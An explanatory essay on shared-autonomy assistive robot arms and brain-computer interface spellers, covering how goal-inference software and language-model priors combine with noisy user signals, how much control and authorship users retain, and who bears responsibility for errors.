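Suppose the table holds six objects and two bins. There are 12 ways to put one object in one bin, so specifying the choice takes log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. Each signal is one of three, so it carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Two signals in a row allow only nine combinations, but a third raises that to 27, so three error-free signals are enough to specify the choice.

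Specifying the whole movement would take far more information. If the arm makes 40 moves, each a free choice among seven actions, the person has to supply 40 × 2.81, or about 112 bits, which takes at least 71 signals.

Three signals are enough only if the user memorises a code, such as "left, left, neutral" for the kettle and the second bin. With ARAS, people signal the direction they want, which is easier but takes more signals. The simulated users signalled left or right for about 14 of the 31 seconds. This repetition lets ARAS recover from a wrong signal or adjust when the user changes their mind.

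### The test with 23 people

Rabiee and colleagues then tested a real arm with 23 healthy adults, using three cups and three bins. Each person did 30 runs in each of three modes. In manual mode, they controlled every movement with keys, including grasping and releasing. With ARAS, they used only the left and right keys. In the "autonomous" mode, they said what they wanted, and a hidden professional operated the arm to imitate a nearly perfect robot.

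People succeeded in 92.88% of runs with ARAS, compared with 86.46% in manual mode and 95.60% with the hidden operator. The difference between ARAS and manual mode was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), but ARAS was reliably faster and needed fewer key presses. For someone who can produce only two signals, matching a person with a full set of keys would be a large gain.

The test was easier than the system's design might suggest. The objects stayed in the same places, and each cup went into its matching bin, so participants carried out only three of the nine possible cup-and-bin combinations. One error-free signal could have distinguished these three. No participant was paralysed or used head movements or brain signals, which would produce more errors than a keyboard.

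Rabiee and colleagues also conclude that people felt more in control with ARAS than with the autonomous mode, but their questionnaire supports this only indirectly. It asked about satisfaction, effort, confidence, flexibility and how much help people wanted. ARAS scored particularly well on flexibility, but a person can find a system flexible without feeling that its movements are their own.

### When the goal is not on the list

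ARAS can choose only among objects that its camera software recognises. If the woman wants a book to the left of the mugs, and the software has no category for books, ARAS still divides all the probability among the mugs, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Her signals might be very unlikely for someone who wanted the left mug, but if they are a hundred times less likely for someone who wanted any other mug, the left mug still gets a probability of about 0.98.

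In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), Zurek, Bobu and colleagues demonstrated the problem by steering a simulated arm along the best path to a goal missing from its list. The probability of one of the listed goals soon rose to almost 1. A system that gave the machine more control as this probability rose would have left the user with no control.

Many shared-autonomy systems combine the two sources of control by policy blending:

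u = (1 − α) × human + α × machine

Here u is the movement the arm makes, and α is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. When α is 0.5, if the person steers left at 10 cm per second and the machine steers forward at the same speed, the arm moves diagonally, at 5 cm per second in each direction. Designers often increase α as the arm nears the predicted goal or as the software becomes more confident in its prediction.

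Zurek and colleagues propose basing α on how well the best goal explains the person's input in absolute terms. They first calculate W, the effort the person would have wasted if that were really their goal. W is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish from here, minus the cheapest path from the start. In its simplest form, the confidence is:

β = t × k / 2W

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in which the arm can move. The person's share of control is 1/β, up to a maximum of 1. After ten steps in three dimensions, a waste of 3 gives β = 5, and the person keeps a fifth of the control. A waste of 30 gives β = 0.5, and the person keeps all of it. If every goal on the list has low confidence, the software can ask the person to demonstrate the new task and add it to the list.

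Eleven people tried this method on the simulated arm, using a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the method worked about as well as ordinary blending. When the goal was missing, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending, which pulled the arm towards a listed goal nearby. In one task, which required pouring from a cup at an unlisted place, blending forced some people to the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. The arm still moved smoothly, so an observer who judged only the movement might have thought that blending was working well.

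The method has trouble distinguishing an unlisted goal from noisy input. Zurek and colleagues note that a very noisy operator who wants a listed goal may appear to want a new one. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues warn that a robot may also make the opposite mistake and take an unlisted goal for slight noise in the input.

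A narrow channel makes that second mistake hard to avoid. Zurek's participants could move the arm in three dimensions and rotate it, so a path towards an unlisted object often did not fit any listed one. With only left, right and neutral, reaching for the book and reaching for the left mug can produce identical signals, which no calculation can tell apart. The user needs a way to say "none of these", and ARAS does not provide one. A neutral signal might mean that she is satisfied, has given up or is not paying attention.

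### Helping before the goal is known

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes two further weaknesses of blending. First, averaging two good decisions can produce a bad one. If the person steers left around a vase and the machine steers right, the averaged command steers straight into the vase. Second, blending usually provides no help until the software can predict a single goal. In the paper's experiment on eating with a robot arm, blending helped only 31% of the time, and the software took an average of 29.4 seconds to predict a goal with enough confidence to start helping.

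Javdani and colleagues instead have the machine choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

a* = the action a that minimises Σ P(g) × Q(g, a)

Q(g, a) is the cost of taking action a now and then completing goal g in the best way. Suppose the person wants the left mug with probability 0.6 and the right mug with probability 0.4. Moving forward has a cost of 8 for either mug. Moving left has a cost of 7 for the left mug and 12 for the right, or 9 on average. The arm should therefore move forward, even though the left mug is more likely. A system that waited until one mug reached a probability of 0.8 would not help yet.

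This calculation is called hindsight optimization because it assumes the machine will learn the true goal at the next step. The assumption makes the problem simple enough to solve 50 times a second. It also means the machine never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since people get frustrated when a machine keeps questioning them.

Javdani and colleagues also took the precaution of inferring the goal only from the person's inputs. If software infers the goal from the arm's movements, including those the software made itself, its confidence in a guess can rise merely because it has already acted on that guess. ARAS includes the arm's position in its evidence, so it may be more prone to this feedback.

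A drawback of helping early is that the arm in Javdani's system moves even when the person does nothing, because some positions are closer to all the goals than others. She can still change which object the arm reaches, but she has to correct a movement she did not start.

Rabiee and colleagues compared ARAS with Javdani's hindsight optimization in simulation. With a fixed goal, ARAS succeeded in 99.76% of tasks and hindsight optimization in 85.80%. When users changed their minds about both the mug and the bin, the success rates fell to 97.76% and 69.40%. The comparison favours ARAS somewhat, because hindsight optimization assumes that the goal stays the same, while Rabiee and colleagues had trained ARAS on simulated users who sometimes changed their goal.

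### Less effort and less felt control

Javdani and colleagues tested whether people liked the earlier help. In their first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimization than with blending. But they felt less in control with it and tended to prefer blending, though this preference was not statistically significant. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own".

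The people who preferred hindsight optimization tended to let the arm do most of the moving and used the joystick only to direct it to the right object. When those who preferred blending used hindsight optimization, they often steered against the arm, which was following a different route from the one they had in mind.

In the second, harder experiment, participants had to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. Javdani and colleagues analysed data from 22 able-bodied people, who tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full automation. With each increase in automation, people moved the joystick less and felt less in control. Hindsight optimization was faster than blending or direct control. But this time people liked hindsight optimization more than blending and ranked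 it higher.

The difficulty of the task probably explains the difference. Grasping a cup with two joysticks is fairly easy, so help adds little and the loss of control is noticeable. Turning a fork to face downwards with a two-way joystick is tedious, and participants most wanted help with that part. Blending helped mainly at the end, when they could have managed by themselves.

Full automation was the fastest, but people on average ranked it below direct control, although the difference was not statistically significant. The arm chose the bite without asking, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted. Because people lost the choice of bite as well as the work of steering, the result doesn't show how they would feel about a fully automatic arm that fetched the bite they wanted.

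*Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm* (Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which people with motor impairments preferred manual control to full automation because they saw the robot as a tool for regaining self-determination. Pascher and colleagues' software shows a suggested direction of movement as an arrow, and the arm uses the suggestion only if the person accepts it. In their studies, this was faster and less demanding than switching between controls by hand.

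More help from software does not always make a person feel less in control. *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports on a week spent with Henry Evans, a man with quadriplegia who steers a mobile robot by moving his head. The software adds its own movements to his and does not reduce his share of control as its confidence rises. It mainly aligns the gripper, while he decides when to extend the arm and how to approach the object. It provides only a fifth of its normal help on any joint he is steering himself. With this help, Evans fetched a drink can in 70% less time, and in all three test tasks he agreed or strongly agreed that he felt in control.

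Evans is only one person, and he has taken part in many robotics studies, but his case suggests that how much control a person feels depends on which movements the machine takes over as well as how many. He kept the movements that expressed his decisions, while Javdani's participants had to share every movement with the machine, including those they wanted to make themselves.

### A copilot for brain signals

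A brain signal recorded through the scalp is noisier than a joystick signal, so software that guesses the user's goal can help more. Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested such a "copilot" in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). The four participants wore electrode caps. Three had no motor impairment. The fourth, a man paralysed from the waist down, controlled the device by trying to move his legs.

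In one task, participants had 24 seconds to move a cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold it there for half a second. The paralysed man's hit rate was 3.9 times as high with the copilot as without it.

In another task, they used a robot arm to move blocks to crosses on a table. The copilot found the blocks and crosses with a camera, and the arm picked up or put down a block automatically when it came within 2.54 cm of one of these goals. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the paralysed man moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. Lee and colleagues also give results for moving a single block:

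| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot helped everyone, but the paralysed man still failed more than two-thirds of the single-block runs. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández says that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not simulate daily life.

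Lee and colleagues do not report in their supplement how the copilot performs with a brain signal that contains no information. If it succeeded almost as often with such a signal as with a real one, the person would be contributing very little. Two other people with paraplegia did not produce strong enough signals when they tried to move their legs, and the researchers did not test them further.

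In the robot arm task, four blocks and four crosses made 16 possible pairs, so a copilot choosing at random would be right about twice in 32 runs. The paralysed man succeeded ten times, which would be very unlikely by luck. By Wolpaw's formula, counting every failure as a wrong choice, his signals and the copilot together conveyed about 0.4 bits per run. The figure for the most successful healthy participant was 3.4 bits, out of a possible 4.

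Chance performance is harder to estimate for the cursor. Visiting a wrong target did not end the attempt, so a copilot could in principle succeed without any brain signal by moving around the circle until it reached the right target. Nothing suggests that this copilot did so. A run with scrambled brain signals would show whether it did, and how much of the improvement depended on the person.

Lee and colleagues did rule out another source of false control. People look at the target they want, and eye movements disturb the electrical signals at the scalp, so a decoder might learn to follow the eyes. During training, they put the prompts at random positions so that gaze direction did not predict the right answer. They later found no consistent sign that the decoder's internal signals revealed where the target was.

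### Who is responsible when the arm takes the wrong object

In one of his early four-block runs, the paralysed man steered the arm to the correct block, but the arm picked up a wrong one. At that stage, the arm would grasp a nearby block only if that block also had the highest score, which depended on its distance and on the movement direction the software had decoded. For later runs, Lee and colleagues used a simpler rule based on distance alone.

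It did not matter which block he moved. But suppose the wrong object had been a visitor's hot coffee, and the arm had spilled it on her. His brain signal would have helped cause the spill, since the arm would not have been there without it. He would not have intended to touch the coffee, though, and he would have done what the device required to get the object he wanted. The arm would have gone to the coffee instead because of the scoring rule, which the researchers had chosen.

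Other mistakes might have happened because he steered towards the coffee by accident, the decoder misread a correct attempt, or the camera failed to recognise the cup he wanted. An investigator can tell these causes apart by asking how the result would have changed if the same software had received a different signal, or if different software had received the same signal. If no signal the user could send would have fetched the right cup, it makes little sense to blame him for sending the wrong one.

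Brain interfaces also raise the question of whether the user acted at all. Steffen Steinert, Christoph Bublitz and colleagues have examined how philosophical and legal ideas of action apply to someone who affects the world without moving their body. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced American criminal law, defines an act as a bodily movement. Under a literal reading of that definition, a man who deliberately used a brain-controlled arm to hit someone would not have acted.

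One reply is that the definition was written for people who could affect the world only by moving their bodies. The law requires an act mainly to avoid punishing mere thoughts. Trying to move a leg to swing a robot arm is more than a thought, because the person does it on purpose to produce a result. A court could also treat the person's brain activity as a bodily movement, or the arm as a tool like a remote control. Either reading would stretch the usual meaning of the words, so legislators should say plainly that deliberate control of a device counts as an act.

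This reply does not cover signals that the person never meant to send. Evans's legs sometimes shook involuntarily, which moved his head and could set his robot moving. Criminal law does not normally treat a spasm as a voluntary act, but a person can still be liable for the earlier decision to use the device. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure, because he had known he was prone to seizures and had driven anyway. By the same reasoning, someone who knows spasms move his robot might be at fault for leaving it switched on next to a baby.

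The analogy is limited because a driver can usually find another way to travel, whereas a person with quadriplegia may depend on the robot to drink or scratch an itch. A standard of reasonable care should consider what the user would lose by not using the robot and what the user could have known. Evans, for example, could not detect some of his system's sensor errors until the robot moved.

The user may be unsure whether he or the device made a mistake, or may be sure and wrong. The philosopher Pim Haselager has raised this problem for brain interfaces whose software compensates for a noisy signal, and the experiments with random cursors and sham hands show that the worry is realistic. The user's sincere statement that he did or did not move the arm is therefore weak evidence about who caused the accident.

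Javdani and colleagues found that people's comments about failure also depended on how much control they had. Eight participants failed at least once with full automation, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Nineteen failed at least once under direct control, but only two commented on their own performance, while others mentioned the system, the joystick or their view of the plate. When control was shared, people did not blame the system even for mistakes the algorithm had made. These comments were voluntary and came from a small group, but they suggest that some users of shared autonomy may not blame the machine when it is at fault.

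A record of the person's signals, the goal probabilities and the arm's actions would be better evidence than anyone's impression. ARAS already calculates all three at each step. The record could show, for example, that the woman signalled right for three seconds while the arm continued to the left. Some cases would remain unclear because the record could not show what she wanted, especially if the channel produces the same signals for different goals.

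In Matthias's terms, there is a responsibility gap if the user, the manufacturer and the researchers all took reasonable care. The law could still require compensation without finding anyone at fault. It could make the user pay for any harm, as it makes employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes even if the employer did nothing wrong. The objection is that disabled people would then have to pay for the risks of a device they need and did not design. Making the manufacturer pay, or requiring insurance, would spread the cost and still compensate the visitor with the coffee burn. Neither would establish who is to blame, but it may be that nobody should be blamed for an accident that happens despite everyone's care.

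Designers can make some of these cases easier to judge by giving the user a separate "stop" signal. This fourth signal would raise the maximum information per input from 1.58 bits to 2. If the signal worked reliably and the user had time to send it, her failure to send it would be evidence that she accepted what the arm was doing. Without a stop signal, we can't infer whether she accepted it from the fact that she didn't stop the arm.

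## A brain-operated speller with a language model

A brain-operated speller gives its user far more options than the robot arm's left, right and neutral. The usual design offers 36 characters, so a patient user can write anything. But signals from the scalp are noisy, so software has to work out which character the user wanted. Many spellers now combine these signals with a language model's prediction of the next letter, based on the text so far. If the arm's software chooses the wrong mug, everyone can see the arm reach for it. A language model's mistake is harder for other people to spot, because it usually looks like something a person would write.

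### From flashes to letters

Farwell and Donchin built the first speller of this kind, which *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers* describes. It uses the P300, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 300 ms after a person notices something they have been watching for. Choosing a character takes four steps:

1. The screen shows 36 characters in six rows and six columns. The user looks at the one they want and counts its flashes.
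2. The software flashes each row and each column once, in random order, which makes 12 flashes.
3. Two of the flashes, one row and one column, include the character the user is watching. They are rare enough to stand out and produce a P300, while the other ten should not.
4. The software finds the row and the column that produced a P300 and types the character where they cross.

One round of flashes is rarely enough because other brain activity obscures the response, so the software repeats the round and adds up the evidence. Farwell and Donchin's speller reached 95% accuracy at about 26 seconds per character.

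The device detects which item on the screen has the user's attention. It does not read thoughts, so someone who wants to write "water" has to pick out five letters.

### When the prior outweighs the brain signal

A language model can speed this up by supplying some of the evidence. The software combines the two sources with Bayes' rule, as ARAS did for mugs and bins. For two letters, the rule says:

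final odds = odds from the brain signal × odds from the prior

Suppose a man wants to ask about his daughter, "Has Bex called the doctor?" He has spelled "Has Be" and is now watching the "x". The brain signal favours "x" over "e" by 4 to 1. But the language model gives "Has been" a high probability, so its prior favours "e" over "x" by 20 to 1. The final odds are 20/4, or 5 to 1, in favour of "e". If we ignore the other letters, "e" has a probability of 5/6, or 83%, and the speller types it.

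If the prior is correct, so is the calculation, and "e" would be the right letter on five out of six occasions with the same text and the same brain signal. But the prior comes from what people in general write, so it underestimates how often someone with a daughter called Bex will write her name.

More flashes could let the man type "x". If each round independently favours "x" by 4 to 1, two rounds favour it by 16 to 1, which is still too little to outweigh the prior, but three favour it by 64 to 1, which is enough. However, some spellers save time by stopping as soon as one character is probable enough. With a threshold of 80%, the speller would type "e" after the first round, because the prior makes "e" probable enough before there is enough brain signal to correct it.

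Designers can also weaken the prior by raising its odds to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.25, odds of 20 to 1 shrink to about 2.1 to 1, and the speller types "x", but it also makes more mistakes in ordinary words. *When More Is Not Better* (2026) suggests adapting the language support to the strength of the brain evidence. That may improve average accuracy, but if the prior counts for more when the signal is weak, it will have the most influence over the people with the weakest signals, some of whom have no other good way to object.

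A personal prior would help this man, because a model trained on his own messages would soon learn about Bex. But it would still work against him whenever he wanted to say something he had never said before.

### How much of the text comes from the brain

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues measured the two contributions in an August 2026 preprint, *Quantifying large language model influence in brain computer interface communication for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. The researchers took recordings of 3,373 selections that 47 people with ALS had made with P300 spellers and decoded them again with 25 different priors. These ranged from simple 5-gram models, which look only at the last few items of text, to a language model with 46.7 billion parameters. Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface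 spelling errors* (2026) summarises the results.

On average, the brain signal accounted for 91.4% of the result and the prior for 8.6%. These shares hardly changed across the 21 priors that were neural language models. In 4.4% of selections, the system typed the right character when the brain signal alone would have produced a wrong one.

The shares are fractions of the "posterior displacement", which is how far the two sources together move the probabilities of the characters. A simplified version with two letters shows the idea. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into the addition of distances, so the neural share is:

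neural share = |log brain odds| / (|log brain odds| + |log prior odds|)

If the brain signal favours a letter by 1,000 to 1 and the prior favours one by 2 to 1, the distances are about 10 bits and 1 bit, and the neural share is 0.91. For the "x" in "Bex", the distances are 2 bits and 4.3 bits, and the neural share is 0.32.

A high average neural share can therefore hide a low share on the letters that matter most. "Has Bex called the doctor" has 25 characters, counting spaces. If the neural share is 0.94 for 24 of them and 0.32 for the "x", the average is still about 0.915, nearly the same as in the preprint. But the speller has typed "Bee" instead of "Bex", so the question no longer names the person the user meant.

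Correcting the spelling afterwards could make the problem worse. *Connecting a P300 speller to a large language model* proposes using a language model to do this, and simulates it with existing recordings. Such a model might reasonably change the sentence to "Has he called the doctor?" The man's wife would then answer a question about the wrong person, with no misspelling to warn her.

The preprint's figures suggest that the prior had little influence in most cases and a great deal in a few, since its average share was 8.6% but its median share was only 2.9%. A general language model would probably do the most damage to names, medical terms and private jokes. It would be more useful to report the neural share separately for characters to which the prior gave a low probability, along with how often the prior replaced a correct character with a wrong one.

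A low neural share does not always mean that the person has less control. In 4.4% of selections, the user got the letter they wanted only because of the prior. A good prior can help the speller follow the user's wishes in ordinary text, though it can hinder this when the text is unusual.

Yesil Science points out another limit of the preprint: the researchers used old recordings, so the participants never saw the new output and could not adapt to it. A man who learns that his speller always gets "Bex" wrong might start writing "my daughter" instead. His accuracy would rise, but the language model would have changed what he says.

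### Choosing a whole sentence

Other systems let the user select whole words or phrases. ChatBCI-Assist, which engineers at Rutgers University presented in November 2026, adds a language model's suggestions to the flashing letters. Shore News Network's *Rutgers Engineers Build AI System That Turns Brain Signals Into Words* gives the example of a user who wants to say "I want water". Spelling it takes about a dozen selections, but the user can pick the suggestion "Give me water" with one.

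The researchers tested copy spelling, in which participants had to reproduce a sentence word for word, and semantic spelling, in which they only had to convey its meaning. Chip.pl's *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI* (2026) reports that ten healthy participants averaged 19.7 characters a minute in copy spelling and 30.7 in semantic spelling, nearly two and nearly three times the speed of a conventional system that completes words from a dictionary. Chip.pl notes that the language model may write most of the message, so the higher speed does not mean that the device reads the brain three times faster.

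A choice from 36 equally likely items carries at most 5.2 bits, whether the item is a letter or a phrase. Spelling "I want water" takes 12 choices, which could carry up to 62 bits, while picking "Give me water" takes one choice and the model supplies the rest. Both ask for the same thing, but "Give me water" is an order. A thirsty man may not care about the difference, though he might if the nurse were already annoyed with him.

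Laleh Najafizadeh, who led the research, argues that systems should predict what people intend to communicate instead of reproducing every word. That is a reasonable aim for someone who may otherwise need a minute or more to ask for a drink. Participants also said that the system took less effort and that the semantic mode was easier. The user can always reject the suggestions and spell the message out, but that takes a dozen selections instead of one, so a tired user may settle for a sentence that is only roughly right.

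An abbreviation leaves more of the wording to the user. A user who types the first letter of each word constrains the whole sentence, although many sentences share the same initials. SpeakFaster, a system for people who type with their eyes, expands heavily abbreviated text into full phrases. In *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, two people with ALS wrote 29% to 60% faster with it than before.

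A chatbot that drafts replies leaves less to the user. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* described how Bradford Smith, a man with ALS who moves a cursor with a Neuralink brain implant, tried an app that listened to a conversation and suggested answers from the chatbot Grok. A friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, and Smith chose the suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. If the app offered four replies, his choice carried at most two bits of information. Smith decided to make the joke, but the chatbot generated it, and a friend who did not know about the app would have credited Smith with the idea.

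Choosing a drafted reply resembles choosing a greeting card, which nobody considers dishonest, but the recipient of a card knows that someone else wrote it. Friends and relatives use a person's words to judge his mood, his humour and how well he is thinking, and a drafted reply is weaker evidence of all three. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) offers a way to measure part of this loss. The researchers train software to identify who wrote each of a set of messages, then test how often it still can after an AI assistant rewrites them. A similar test could compare a user's unaided writing with the replies he accepts from a chatbot.

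### A speech implant used at home

Implants record much clearer signals than electrodes on the scalp, so their users can supply more of the message themselves. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on a man with ALS who joined the trial in 2023 at age 45. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tries to say a sentence, a neural network estimates the probability of each of 39 English speech sounds every 80 ms. Language models then find the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

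Words appear on the screen as he tries to speak. When he finishes, the software repeats the decoding and a large language model rescores the candidate sentences, so the final text can differ from what he first saw. Discover's *From thoughts to words* describes a similar procedure for an implant from the same university, in which the large language model helped choose among 100 candidates.

Over nearly two years, the man used the device at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. Before that, he communicated at 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, and at 6.8 by speaking to people who had learned to understand him.

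Earlier implants were slower or less accurate. In 2023, a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute for a woman with ALS. According to UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*, 23.8% of the words were wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 9.1% with a vocabulary of 50. A short word list is a very strong prior, which prevents many errors by ruling out nearly everything a user could say. Users of a newer device try to move their fingers as if typing. Its top speed is 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Rock-Torcivia's *Brain implant lets paralyzed patients type with their thoughts at near-able-bodied speeds* (2026).

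| Implant and task | Words a minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | 76.2% of words |
| Typing implant, best participant | 22 | 98.4% of words |
| Card and colleagues, copying aloud | 30.6 | over 99% of words |
| Card and colleagues, copying silently | 49.7 | 96.5% of words |
| Card and colleagues, free use at home | 56 | 53.3% of sentences fully correct at first |

Card and colleagues report a best accuracy of 99.2% of words, in a copying task where the man tried to say sentences shown on a screen. The 56 words a minute come from his own conversations at home, where there was no set text to check against, so he rated each sentence himself. The researchers asked him to be strict. He rated 53.3% of sentences as fully correct at once and corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% as "mostly correct", which for him meant that at least about two-thirds of the words were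 right, and 7.7% as incorrect.

The gap between the two settings is larger than it may look. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If each word independently had a 99.2% chance of being right, about 92% of such sentences would contain no mistakes. At the 96.5% he reached when copying silently, the figure would be about 68%. At home, 53.3% of his sentences contained no mistakes. Part of the difference has ordinary causes, including tiredness, long utterances and an older decoder he used for most of the period. Card and colleagues say that free conversation was less accurate than prompted speech.

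Accuracy on cued text also doesn't show how accurate the speller is in conversation. People copying text have a finished sentence in front of them. In conversation they may change their minds halfway, use a nickname or start from one of Maslen and Rainey's hazy intentions, so there is no exact sentence to compare the output with. The language model may also predict the test sentences better than it predicts his jokes.

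His own ratings are the best evidence available, and he said he pressed the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences. The ratings could still be too generous. In the experiments with random cursors, people often took credit for movements that happened to go the right way. Someone who sees a fluent sentence close to what he meant might likewise accept it as his own. The decoder learns from the sentences he confirms, so any such mistakes would become training data.

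The errors can also be fluent. The man rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, but a colleague who read it could not tell that any words were wrong.

### Facilitated communication

People have been badly wrong before about who was writing. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who cannot speak, often someone with autism, while that person points to letters. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen brought it to the United States around 1990. Clients thought to have severe intellectual disabilities seemed to produce essays and poems. Some also seemed to accuse their parents of sexual abuse, and authorities separated families as a result.

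In 1993, Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson and colleagues tested 12 clients and 9 helpers at a centre in New York State. The client and the helper each looked at a picture that the other could not see, and the client had to type what was in their own picture. Sometimes the two pictures were the same. When they differed, the clients never typed what was in their own picture but sometimes typed what was in the helper's.

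Other researchers showed the client an object while the helper was out of the room, then asked about it when the helper came back. In controlled tests of these kinds, researchers repeatedly found that the messages came from the helpers. In 1994 the American Psychological Association concluded that the method had no scientific support.

Most of the helpers were sincere. Daniel Wegner and colleagues later asked students to help a partner answer simple questions by sensing tiny movements in the partner's fingers. The partner was working with the experimenters and had not heard the questions. The answers were mostly right, so they must have come from the students, yet the students gave the partner much of the credit. They made the opposite mistake from people who claimed control of a cursor that moved at random. Neither a helper's honest report nor the quality of the writing was therefore evidence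 of who wrote it.

The picture test works because it gives the client information that the helper lacks. If that information appears in the message, the client must have contributed it. If only the helper's information appears, the client probably contributed nothing.

### A picture test for AI assistance

The same test would work for a language model. Suppose the conversation on the screen is about tea and coffee, and only the user sees a card with the word "trombone". The experimenters pick each word at random from a list of 1,000, so a system that ignored the brain would be right about once in 1,000 trials. If the system typed "trombone" and other unlikely words correctly 90% of the time, each word would carry about 8.5 bits by Wolpaw's formula, and those bits must have come from the user.

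The context should sometimes favour a particular wrong answer, as the helper's different picture did. For example, the model might be given "Would you like milk in your ..." while the user's card shows "trumpet". The experimenters could then count how often the system produces the card's word and how often it produces the expected one, which would show how far the prior can override the user. They should also run trials with mismatched brain recordings, the same check that the cursor copilot needed.

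Ordinary copying tests partly show whether the person or the language model is producing the messages. The model in Card's study had no access to the sentence on the screen, and no model could predict 99% of the words in unfamiliar sentences without his brain signals. The man was therefore clearly producing the messages, which clients in facilitated communication could not show about theirs. It is still uncertain how many words the model changed, and whether they were the unusual ones.

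For systems that suggest whole sentences, the card could describe a message without giving its wording, such as "Say no to the visit, because your sister is coming on Thursday." Judges who had not seen the card would then read the finished message and choose its meaning from several options. The test should include refusals, complaints and unpopular opinions, since a chatbot may tend to suggest something more agreeable.

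Tests with assigned messages still don't show how accurately the device decodes sentences a user composes himself. To check this, the researchers could hide the decoded text for a random sample of his own sentences and have him spell out what he meant before they show it to him. With the head mouse, the man in Card's study would need about 1.7 minutes for an average sentence, or just under three hours for 100. This would be tedious, but it would give the first independent estimate of how accurately the device conveys his own words.

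He rates and corrects sentences by looking at buttons or moving a cursor, and neither method passes through the language model. Clients in facilitated communication lacked this safeguard, because the helper who held a client's hand also controlled every "yes", "no" and "that isn't what I meant".

### Tracing the text and showing doubt

He, Siok and Wang (2026), in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, note that language models raise the question of "who said what". Researchers have begun to answer it by changing one source at a time.

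Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, replaced brain recordings with random noise. In a common test of sentence decoding, the software still scored 66.3% with noise. Recordings of different sentences differed in length, and the software had learned to use length as a clue. When all recordings were the same length and the test sentences were new to the software, it scored close to chance with noise.

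They then used real recordings of people listening to speech. The software had to pick which of 1,464 three-second audio clips each person had heard, and it was right 44% of the time. Adding evidence from other parts of the same sentence raised this to 52%. The gain disappeared when the researchers grouped the parts at random, so they could credit 44 percentage points of the accuracy to the brain signal at that moment and 8 to context. The participants were listening, so the figures do not apply to spellers or speech implants, but developers of both could use the method.

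Showing users when the system is unsure would also help, but the system's confidence can mislead. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* finds that current systems are not reliably more confident in correct predictions than in wrong ones. A prior can make this worse. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal Under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, measured confidence as the lead of the top answer over the second. In one case, adding a prior moved the correct answer up from 40th place to 7th, but it also increased the lead of the wrong answer at the top from 0.07 to 3.54.

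The effect depended on how low the brain signal had ranked the correct answer. When the correct answer had started second or third, the prior fixed 42% of the errors with the smallest leads and 84% of those with the largest, so a large lead was a good sign. When it had started between 21st and 50th, the figures were 1.4% and 0.6%, so a large lead was a bad sign. In nearly half of the errors that remained, the correct answer had started below 20th place. Adjusting the confidence scale cannot fix this, because the order of the scores is wrong.

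Zhang and Liu recommend keeping the brain's scores and the prior's scores separate. In their experiment, the decoder could offer a short list of answers or decline to answer. It could answer 74.5% of the time using both sets of scores, compared with 56.7% using only the combined lead. In both cases, about 92% of the lists contained the correct answer.

A speller could use the same information. In the example of Bex, the brain signal alone favours "x", but the final result is "e". The software could type the "e" in grey and show a small "x" beside it, which the man could select with one choice. Gorenshtein's figures suggest that about one character in 23 would be marked even though the prior had been right, and wrong changes would add more marks. Marking only names and other words that alter the meaning would be less distracting, but the software would have to recognise them.

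### Holding a person to a decoded sentence

A person who reads a sentence on the screen and then chooses to send it has adopted it, much as a manager adopts a letter by signing it. In Card's system, the man sees the text and can correct it before the computer speaks it aloud, so it is fair to treat him as the speaker, even of words the language model supplied.

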